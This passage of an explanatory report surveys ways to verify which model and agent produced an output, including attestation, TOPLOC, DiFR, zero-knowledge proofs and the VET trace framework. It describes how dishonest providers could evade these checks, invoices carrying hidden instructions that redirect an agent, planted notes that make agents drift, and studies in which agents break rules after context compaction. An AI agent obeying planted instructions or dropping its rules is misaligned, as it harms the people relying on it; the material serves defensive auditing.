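Confidential computing slows a model down because the main processor and the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one NVIDIA H100, a GPU released in 2022. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, and Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, also tested the H100. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai,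 so they may have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

| Benchmark | Test | Loss of throughput | Extra delay before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | H100, one request at a time | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Cai and colleagues | H100, 64 requests at once | 2.9% | 16.2% |
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4% to 8% | – |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100, Mistral 7B | 15.0% | 21.8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 27.8% |
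| Asad and Grunseid | B200, well-configured software | about 1% to 3% | – |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, standard software | 30% to 40% | – |

Wang, Waqas and Smith report throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they calculated these as percentages of the slower speed in confidential mode. The table gives losses as percentages of the normal speed, as Cai and colleagues do.

The figures may vary so much because the slowdown depends on how often a program sends commands to the GPU. On the B200, calculations take about as long as usual in confidential mode, but each command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In Asad and Grunseid's test program, which sends about 181 commands for each step of text generation, confidential mode raised the time per step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the program bundled the commands in advance, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589. A provider that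 handles many requests at once spreads the fixed delays over more work, which fits the difference between Cai and colleagues' two throughput figures. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found a smaller penalty for larger batches and longer inputs on NVIDIA's H200.

A loss of about 3% is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a busy provider with well-configured software. Cai and colleagues think the larger problem is adoption, since a provider needs suitable hardware and must be willing to give customers the evidence. The B200 figures exclude the time that attestation and start-up take.

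### Who offers attested inference

Apple runs the best-known system, Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the user's device. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post from 2024, the device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements match a software release in a public log. The device acts as both verifier and relying party, so the user doesn't have to do anything. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that researchers can use to download the released programs and check the log's consistency.

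In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and will publish all of it for inspection, but that the full protections will arrive gradually during a summer preview. To protect privacy, the servers are supposed to keep nothing after a request, so evidence about a past answer would have to be on the user's device.

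Business customers who want evidence of which model answered have fewer choices. The table is current as of late November 2026, except for the Google entry, which dates from June.

| Company | Evidence for customers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | a closed test with a small group of customers |
| Anthropic | a design paper, but no known service |
| Google | secure hardware, but no published program to compare with the hashes |
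| Cohere | a service on secure hardware, with a plan to publish its serving software |
| Phala, NEAR AI, Chutes | statements that customers can check before sending a prompt |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test of Private Inference in November. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, notes that OpenAI had not disclosed how the service works, who was testing it or when it would launch. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles, but *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises it for offering no implementation that others could deploy. *OpenPcc* also criticises Google's Private AI Compute for being closed source, with no program file to inspect. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to let independent auditors read the serving software.

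Miller (2026) estimates in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that providers who rely on TEEs handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day. If the wholesaler wanted attested answers without waiting for its provider, it could rent a confidential machine with an H100 from Google Cloud and run an open model there. It could not do this with M-2026-05 because that model is closed.

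Model developers have their own reason to adopt attestation, since it can protect their weights on other companies' computers. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a design in which the developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only after checking the machine's attestation. The user also checks the attestation before sending data. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports on a standard from OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, for this kind of key release. The standard's public test suite runs on synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs. A service that passes the tests has sound logic, but an auditor would still have to check the hardware.

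### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the software is unchanged, not that it behaves well. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives, and that an agent controlled by hidden instructions still passes every check on its model's hash. If M-2026-05 approves one fraudulent invoice in 500, attestation does not change that rate.

The receipt does prove which prompt the model received, so it can help with some causes that have nothing to do with the weights. Applied to the five explanations for the payment of 9 June, and assuming that the hardware and serving software worked properly, it would give these results:

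| What happened | What the receipt shows |
|---|---|
| A former contractor ran a copy of the agent with a copied key | nothing unusual, because the copy used the right model |
| An engineer deleted the rule about bank details | the rule is missing from the prompt |
| The provider served a cheaper model | the weights have the wrong hash |
| The invoice contained hidden instructions | all hashes match, but the prompt contains the hidden text |
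| A clerk put false details on file | nothing unusual |

The processor does not verify that the contents of the prompt are true. The agent's notes, its tool results and the supplier's bank details all come from outside the provider's machine, and any of them could be false. The receipt also can't show what the harness did with the answer, unless the harness runs on an attested machine too.

The comparison is only as reliable as the published reference values. If the provider writes the serving software, publishes the software's hash and keeps the source code secret, a match shows that the machine ran the software the provider said it would, but the customer doesn't know what that software does. As with the nightly tests, every check would match if the provider had used a cheaper model from the first day, because it would have published that model's hash. An outside laboratory could make this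 substitution detectable by testing the weights before release and publishing their hash itself.

Public source code helps only if somebody examines it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software that several of these services share, and says four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a flaw in the encryption at Venice, a reseller. Apple (2026) published a report for which Ernst & Young examined Apple's controls over the system that sets up its Private Cloud Compute servers. Such an examination can show whether the publisher of the reference values follows its own procedures, but not whether each program is free of faults.

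Attestation can also miss attacks that happen after the software loads, because that is when the processor measures it. NVIDIA says attestation usually happens once, at start-up. If an attacker takes over the serving software an hour later, the measurement stays the same. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists weaknesses in the application among the risks its design doesn't cover.

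In November 2026 an attacker exploited software flaws at NEAR AI and ran malicious code, although the secure hardware was working as intended. In a separate breach at Phala, the affected server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. An auditor therefore needs to check that the attestation statement came from the machine that handled the request, that the machine's protection was switched on, and that no known flaw affected that version of the software on 9 June.

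The guarantee also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have extracted attestation keys, and Help Net Security notes that a stolen key produces valid signatures just as an authorised one does. OPAQUE refers its users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware in Google's data centres, and for the most sensitive components it requires evidence rooted in chips from at least two independent vendors.

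Physical access matters especially when substitution is suspected, because the suspect may own the machine. Birkholz and colleagues note that a verifier may want to trust only particular devices in secure premises, not every device from the same manufacturer. An anonymous reseller that keeps the server in its own building has both a motive to fake the statement and the access to attempt it. The same statement is stronger evidence if the server is in the data centre of a cloud company that has no stake in which model answers, and if that company confirms that the chip is its own.

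## Re-running the model and cryptographic proofs of inference

An auditor who doesn't trust the provider's machine can re-execute the claimed model on another one. The auditor gives the model the recorded prompt and output, and checks whether it could have produced that output. This requires the model's weights and a detailed log, but no secure hardware and no new answers from the service. It also tests the record of 9 June itself, rather than whatever the service runs in July.

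### Scoring a recorded output

A model generates an answer one token at a time. When the answer already exists, the model can process it together with the prompt and calculate the probability of every recorded token in one pass. This is often three to five times as fast as generating the text, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025).

The average log-likelihood summarises these probabilities. For an output of *n* tokens after a prompt *x*, it is:

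L = (1/n) × Σ ln P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

L is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more the model expected the text. Suppose the auditor had the weights of both M-2026-05 and a cheaper model, and the log contained the agent's reason for approving the payment, "Bank details match records". If each word is one token, the probabilities might be:

| Token | M-2026-05 | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
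| Bank | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| details | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| match | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| records | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| **Average log-likelihood** | **−0.30** | **−0.74** |

Multiplying each column gives 0.302 and 0.051, so the sentence is 5.9 times as probable under M-2026-05. If the same average gap continued for 40 tokens, the factor would be more than 50 million. A written explanation can therefore be much better evidence than the decision itself, since both models approve most routine invoices.

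An auditor with no second model in mind can compare L with the named model's average, but only on similar tasks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers scores higher than a list of random ones, even when the model wrote both correctly.

Many different texts have the same average, and a dishonest provider can exploit this. Karvonen and colleagues ran a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its temperature until its average matched the original's. A detector that used only the average then did little better than guessing.

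### What the log must contain

Re-execution is only possible if somebody saved the whole input to the call:

| Item | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, after any compaction | every probability depends on all the earlier tokens |
| Tool results | they are part of the prompt, and the database may have changed since June |
| Hidden reasoning | the visible answer depends on it |
| Model version and numerical precision | a 4-bit copy gives different probabilities |
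| Sampling settings | they change the probabilities and can rule out some tokens |
| Seed | it determines the random draws |

The wholesaler's pin file covers most of this list. It has no seed, but it sets the temperature to 0, so the software takes the most probable token and makes no random draws. Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem, because if M-2026-05 reasons before it answers and the provider returns only a summary, nobody outside the provider can repeat the call.

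As with the rank-based test, the log must also be unedited.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Even with a complete log, a second run may not reproduce the first. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

Model servers add numbers in whatever order runs fastest. They process several customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU divides up its sums, so other customers' traffic at 14:02:31 could have changed the last digits of the probabilities for the wholesaler's invoice. The order also differs between chips and between serving software. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, the rest of the batch can also influence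 which sub-networks a token uses.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one the software picks, and the model then generates the rest of the answer from different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though the most probable token was picked at every step.

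Providers can reduce the variation with deterministic serving. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, developed batch-invariant kernels, small GPU programs that give the same result for a request whatever else is in the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have adopted this approach. It also reports that when a single request needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%.

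*CoRun* (2026) proposes keeping the ordinary kernels and padding each batch to a fixed size. *Vosti* (2026) adds that kernels are only part of the solution, because the scheduler and cache determine what data the kernels receive.

If the provider had served M-2026-05 deterministically, an auditor with the same kind of chip and the same software could repeat the call and require an exact match. Otherwise, the auditor needs a comparison that tolerates small differences.

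### TOPLOC and the largest activations

A model calculates many intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to each token. If the provider saves some of them, a checker with the weights can recalculate them later. An ordinary hash of the activations would be useless because the slightest rounding difference would change it. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, found that rounding mostly affects small activations and leaves the largest nearly unchanged. Their method uses only the largest:

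1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer.
2. A program finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each of which is a position and a value. Storing the polynomial takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
3. The checker runs the recorded prompt and output through the model in one pass and finds its own largest activations.
4. The checker compares the two sets. Each number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits.

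With 16-bit activations, the output fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ too much on average. The experiments left a wide margin on both sides of that limit:

| What differed between the two runs | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPUs or the attention software | at most 28 |
| The provider had added a hidden instruction | at least 67 |
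| The provider had used another model | at least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes. But they chose the limits after analysing errors from these experiments, so the method may do worse on hardware they didn't try. They also found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit inference, and expect slight changes to a prompt or a model's weights to be harder to detect.

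TOPLOC is fast enough for regular use. On Llama 2 13B, it added 0.26 milliseconds per token for the provider, and a check took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC to check text that untrusted computers generated for training a model. Checks ran up to 100 times faster than generation, and checking only a random sample further reduced the computation needed.

TOPLOC checks the activations a model produces when it processes a text, so it can't prove which model generated the text. A provider could generate the answer with a small model, then run the finished text through M-2026-05 once and save the activations. The check would pass because the activations did come from M-2026-05.

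### DiFR and the shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues address this loophole by checking the random draws. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines these random numbers, so a checker with the same seed can repeat the draw.

Suppose M-2026-05 is about to write one of two words:

| | "approve" | "hold" |
|---|---|---|
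| Model's score | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Random number from the seed | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total at temperature 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Without the seed, "approve" looks perfectly normal, since the model would choose it 62% of the time. With this seed, the model should have written "hold". The method, Token-DiFR, measures how far the recorded token fell short:

gap = max (sᵢ + T × gᵢ) − (s_rec + T × g_rec)

Here *s* is a token's score, *g* its random number, *T* the temperature and "rec" the recorded token. A match gives a gap of zero, and a record containing "approve" would give 0.3. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with the gaps that rounding normally causes.

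In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest runs. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit copies of the model almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the model's cached data on earlier tokens in 8 bits. Unlike the average log-likelihood, Token-DiFR still worked when the provider adjusted the temperature to hide the change.

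Different hardware made some checks less reliable. With Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed GPUs, the standard score couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. One software package, even when used honestly, differed from the reference about as much as the 8-bit storage did, so the researchers left it out of their main results. An auditor has to decide in advance which software is acceptable, or an honest provider could fail the audit.

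A short record contains too little text for the subtler tests. If the approval call produced 40 tokens, the auditor could combine it with other calls from early June, but the Token-DiFR result would apply to the whole batch rather than to the disputed call. TOPLOC needs only 32 tokens to detect a completely different model, if the provider saved the activations.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, also compares activations, but first compresses them with a random projection that both sides can reproduce. It detected 4-bit copies from two tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, it needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect 8-bit storage about as reliably as TOPLOC did with 0.63. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check the draws, so it has the same loophole.

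The wholesaler's harness should choose the seed and send it with each request. If the provider could name the seed after a dispute began, it could try thousands of seeds until one produced the recorded answer, at least if the answer was short. Sending every test at temperature 0 avoids the need for a seed, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the right model only for temperature 0 requests.

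### How a zero-knowledge proof works

TOPLOC and DiFR require the weights, which the provider of a closed model won't hand over. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that an answer was computed with particular weights without revealing them.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the two properties it needs. It must be hiding, so that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, so that the provider can't later claim it belonged to different weights. For the call of 9 June, the process would be:

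1. The provider converts M-2026-05 to integer arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't matter, and publishes a commitment to the converted weights.
2. The harness sends a prompt, and the integer model answers it.
3. The provider's proving program turns the calculation into equations and shows that it has values for every intermediate step that satisfy all of them.
4. The harness saves the proof with the prompt and answer.
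5. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, without the weights and without running the model.

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. The sumcheck method lets an auditor verify a sum without adding up the terms. It reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms (2³⁰) takes 30 rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*). In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple polynomial that must be consistent with the previous one. A prover who started with a false total would almost certainly fail. For operations that don't reduce to sums, the proof shows that every step appears in a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

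Creating the proof takes much longer than running the model because the prover has to account for every intermediate value. AI chips are also poorly suited to the arithmetic, since they are fastest at low-precision multiplication and proofs need exact integers.

### Proving times

An early system, zkCNN, took 88.3 seconds to prove one run of an image model with 15 million parameters, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). Later systems handle much larger models. The table converts published times into tokens per second, but the comparison is rough because the systems use different hardware and security settings.

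| System | Model and number of parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | a CPU server | 1.4 |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | one A100 GPU | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 44 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | one H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | one H100 GPU | about 110 |

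The Attestable figure comes from the company that makes the system. The company hasn't published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Some older estimates overstate how long proofs take. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM would need weeks for a 2,000-token answer, assuming each token needed its own proof. But Xia and colleagues give 803 seconds for a pass over 2,048 tokens, and newer systems prove a whole generated answer at once.

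Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary 24-thread processor. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. According to Infobae, an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

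Liz Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that each proof in the main benchmark checked only one generated token. The researchers also tried checking every token in a reply and measured no loss of speed. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that the optional check accepts tokens under a looser rule than "most probable", and that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling. A reply that the provider had cut short would also pass.

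Solberg's own system covers every generated token, the stopping rule and the random draws. It proved 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 in 398 seconds. But it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends the system for open models.

### The distance from current services

Prompt length is now a more obvious obstacle than the number of parameters. FlashProve handles up to 1,024 tokens, and the invoice agent's instructions, tool definitions and invoice could easily exceed that. A coding agent may work with hundreds of thousands of tokens. Developers of closed frontier models also often keep their parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't calculate how much computation a proof would take.

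FlashProve also needs about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary software uses to process the same text. That would be too expensive for every chat message but may be affordable for every large payment. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request with Sable at 6.4 cents, which is negligible beside a payment of €48,200.

A harder problem is that commercial services don't normally run the integer version of a model. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. Solberg cites tests in which FlashProve's integer model and the original disagreed on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. An honest provider that served the ordinary model therefore usually couldn't prove its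 answers under the strict rule.

The provider could serve the integer model instead, with some loss of quality. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original 86.3% of the time. The integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, so most disagreements probably affected wording more than ability. Ticong found no announcement that Anthropic would add FlashProve to Claude.

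### Proving only part of a calculation

Several projects reduce the computation needed by checking a random sample of the work. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 parts. The provider commits to the values that pass between the parts before it learns which parts it must prove. Proving five parts took 1,259 seconds. These were always the first and last parts, plus three chosen at random from the other 161, so the chance of catching a single false part among those 161 was 3/161, or 1.9%.

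Repeated audits would eventually expose a provider that always cheated, but it would take 37 independent audits to reach a 50% chance of catching one false part. A single disputed payment allows only one random selection, unless the auditor asks for more parts of the same run. The random choice must also come from a source outside the prover's control. Otherwise, a cheating prover could keep trying new commitments until the selection missed the false part. In a test on GPT-2, it could try one every 12.5 milliseconds, or about 4,800 a minute.

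*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes revealing the activations along one path through the network. For Llama 2 7B, committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388.3 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The evidence for one path was about 3.4 megabytes and included some of the model's weights, which the provider of a closed model might not be willing to reveal.

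Another proposal, *IMMACULATE* (2026), audits only some requests. The auditor sends what looks like an ordinary request and announces the audit only after the provider has answered and committed to its internal scores. The method tolerates floating-point rounding, which produces small random differences, whereas a different model produces a consistent shift.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to prove individual replies from an ordinary floating-point service while keeping the weights, hidden instructions and reasoning secret. The proof checks random parts of the calculation and allows for rounding. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

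The default settings are designed to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole reply, but they allow just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the generated tokens, to be wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even then, a provider could change "hold" to "approve" in a 40-token reply and probably pass. Such a proof could show that M-2026-05 did most of the computation without showing whether it generated the decision to approve the payment.

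### Who has to cooperate

The methods differ in what the provider must do and in who can check the result:

| Method | What the provider must do | What the checker needs | Who can check a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | nothing, if the customer's log is complete | weights, prompt, output | anyone the provider trusts with the weights |
| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | save activations during the call | weights, prompt, output, activations | anyone the provider trusts with the weights |
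| Token-DiFR | accept a seed and disclose how it draws tokens | weights, prompt, output, seed | anyone the provider trusts with the weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof | publish a commitment, serve a model it can prove and create the proof | commitment, prompt, output, proof | anyone |

For an open model, the wholesaler and the supplier could each hire someone to repeat the calculation without relying on the provider. For M-2026-05, the provider could run the check itself, but it is a suspect. It could also give an independent laboratory access to the weights under a confidentiality agreement, but the laboratory would have to confirm that these were the weights the provider had sold as M-2026-05 in June. A zero-knowledge proof would not confirm this either because, as Lim and Yong note, a commitment identifies particular weights and not a product name.

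If the provider has retired M-2026-05, customers can no longer query it, but the provider may still have the weights and could re-run the call. It could create a proof in July for an answer from June if the recorded answer exactly matches what the integer model produces. Lim and Yong caution that a proof of a replay is not evidence that the original calculation took place. If a cheaper model had written the same words in June, the July proof would still pass, although it would show that M-2026-05 would have given the same answer.

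A proof the wholesaler saved in June stays useful even if the provider deletes the weights. *VRMaaS* (2026), a design for proving the scores one model gives another's answers, ties each proof to the version identifiers in force at the time, so retiring a version doesn't affect old proofs. With FlashProve's file sizes, the wholesaler would need to store about 19 megabytes per call, plus one 6.5-megabyte commitment for the model and a copy of the proof-checking program.

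## Verifying the whole agent, beyond its model

To verify that the agent approved the payment, an auditor has to check the model's replies, the tools' results and how the harness connected them. Proof that M-2026-05 wrote "approve" isn't enough, because the harness might have given the model a false look-up result, or called `approve_payment` without waiting for the model's reply.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to verify the whole agent without trusting its operator. It focuses mainly on agents that trade or manage money under their own names, because an operator can secretly act in the agent's place. It mentions developers who impersonated their own agent for financial gain, although the evidence it cites is a post on X.

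### The VET framework

VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. It treats an agent as a pair:

A = (Core, T)

The core is the model, which turns the transcript so far into text and tool calls. T is the set of tools the agent may use. The execution trace lists every step of a run, including the tools' results. An output is authentic if it appears in a valid trace, either as text from the core or as the input to a tool. The approval of INV-20871 is therefore authentic only if M-2026-05 requested it during a run that followed the declared configuration.

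The operator declares that configuration in an Agent Identity Document, which lists every component and how to verify it. The wholesaler's document might contain:

| Component | Description | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Core | M-2026-05, at the provider's web address | notarised transcript, with the notary's public key |
| `look_up_supplier` | the supplier database's address | attested proxy, with the proxy's public key |
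| `approve_payment` | the payment system's address | attested proxy, with the proxy's public key |

Each entry can also contain the hashes of two small programs, one that builds a request from the transcript and one that extracts the result from the reply. Both always give the same output for the same input, so an auditor can rerun them and check that the harness sent the right request. If the first program includes the instructions for version 3.2 and an engineer deletes the rule about bank details, the requests will no longer match the document. An Agent Card describes an agent but gives readers no way to test its outputs against the description.

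The agent's identifier is the hash of the whole document, so any change to an entry produces a new identifier:

ID = H(Agent Identity Document)

To verify a trace, the auditor checks each step's proof and confirms that the steps fit together, with every tool result appearing unchanged in the next request to the core. VET's composition theorem states that the combined proof is reliable if each component's proofs are. A false trace whose steps fit together must contain at least one false step, and the operator would have to forge its proof. If the chance of forging any one proof is at most *p*, the chance of forging a 20-step trace is at most 20*p*.

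The combined proof is only as strong as its weakest part. If the proof for the supplier look-up relies on a secure chip, an attacker who extracts that chip's key can insert a false look-up into an otherwise genuine trace.

### Notarised transcripts and attested proxies

Most agents reach their model over an ordinary secure web connection, whose shared secret would also let the harness forge the provider's replies. A notarised transcript, which Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof, prevents this by bringing in a third party:

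1. The harness and an independent server, the notary, open the connection to the provider together. Each has only part of the secret for the harness's end, so neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The harness sends its request and reads the reply. The notary doesn't learn the text or which provider the harness is using.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The harness gives the auditor the parts it wants to disclose. The auditor checks them against the notary's signature and the provider's public key.

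The provider doesn't have to change anything, and the harness can keep its API key hidden from the auditor. It could hide the prompt in the same way, but then the auditor couldn't confirm that the prompt contained the rule about bank details.

An attested proxy is simpler and faster than notarisation. A program on secure hardware passes messages between the agent and a service and signs a record of them. Because the program reads everything it forwards, including API keys, Grigor and colleagues recommend this method for public data, such as market prices.

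They measured both methods with requests of 500 bytes and replies of about 1,000 bytes. The table gives the delay as a multiple of a direct call:

| Model | Direct call | Attested proxy | Notarised, first message | Notarised, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 1.05 | 1.51 | 3.35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.09 | 1.37 | 3.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.93 |
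| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.00 | 1.77 | 7.89 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.18 | 1.77 | 6.70 |

The paper describes notarised calls as typically taking less than three times as long as direct ones, which is true of the first message, but by the 32nd, calls to four of the five models took longer than that. The delay grows because each request repeats the conversation so far, which gives the harness and the notary more text to process. An invoice agent that makes three calls would lose a few seconds, while a coding agent that makes hundreds would slow down badly. The public notary also accepted only 4 kilobytes from the agent per session, which the invoice agent's instructions and tool definitions could easily exceed. The researchers' own notaries accepted 64 kilobytes.

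To try the framework on a complete agent, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, which makes trading decisions and attaches a proof to each one. It gets prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through an attested proxy. It notarises calls to its core model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because they contain an API key and may contain private instructions. Over 20 runs, a decision took an average of 5.80 seconds, compared with 4.20 seconds when those calls also went through the proxy. The extra 1.60 seconds is acceptable for an agent that trades every hour. The trial measured speed and did not include a dishonest operator.

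### What a valid trace leaves open

A notarised transcript proves what the provider's server returned, not which weights computed it. If the provider ran a cheaper model and labelled the reply "M-2026-05", the notary would still sign it. The GPT-4o calls in the speed tests went to a service called RedPill, so a transcript of them would prove only what RedPill returned. VET can include stronger evidence, such as hardware attestation of the model, but only if the provider supplies it.

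VET assumes that every listed service works as specified and doesn't collude with the operator. This is reasonable for VeriTrade, whose prices come from outside companies, but the wholesaler runs its own supplier database. The wholesaler could change an account number, let the agent look it up, and get a valid proof of the false answer. It also shouldn't run the notary, because anyone with the notary's signing key could help forge transcripts.

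As with attestation receipts, the operator can repeat a run and show only the trace it prefers. If the agent approves one in 500 invoices with changed bank details, the wholesaler would have an even chance of getting an approval within about 350 runs, which would take less than an hour at ten seconds a run. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can withhold or delay outputs. To prevent an operator from presenting an old proof as new, they suggest using timestamps or public random numbers that nobody could have known earlier.

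Finally, VET identifies an agent by its configuration, regardless of who runs it. If a former contractor ran an exact copy of the invoice agent, the copy's traces would be authentic by VET's definition. The auditor would need other evidence to find out who had started the copy.

### The same components with different behaviour

An agent may start behaving differently even when every proof is valid and the operator is honest. Instructions planted in a file can redirect it, and a tool it uses can change while the tool's address stays the same. Neither alters the Agent Identity Document or its hash.

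VET describes an agent as a core and tools, with no separate component for memory. The agent's notes reach the core in the transcript, for example as the result of a tool call. The document can specify which tool supplies the notes, but not what they contain.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found that even irrelevant notes can change what an agent does. They gave eight models 105 professional tasks and varied only the notes about the user. In one task, the agent had to merge a large product catalogue, and its notes mentioned that the user skims novels. An agent influenced by the note would set `validation_mode` to "quick" instead of "comprehensive". For each task, the researchers calculated the share of critical settings that became worse than they were without any notes:

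r = settings that became worse / all critical settings

With neutral notes, *r* was between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the model. With notes about traits such as impatience or thrift, it was between 0.38 and 0.83.

These are worst cases, because an automated process rewrote the tasks to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the note and the setting. When the researchers paired tasks with notes written for other tasks, the excess over neutral notes fell from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4. So the effect is real, but the study doesn't show how large it is in ordinary use.

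Many real tools have settings of this kind. The researchers scanned 6,062 tools on 288 public servers and flagged 10% of the tools as vulnerable. They then tried to cause drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others.

An auditor who suspects a particular note can run the agent from the same point with and without that note. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a score, based on such pairs of runs, that covers changes in the agent's next action, such as a different tool or argument, and the later effects on security and the task.

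### Rules that disappear from long conversations

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether seven models still followed a rule after compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, did a series of routine tasks, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in the prompt, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received it.

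The difference depended on whether the summary kept the rule. Chen had three other models read 81 of the summaries and judge whether each still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule when most of the judges found it in the summary, but broke it 40% of the time when most did not.

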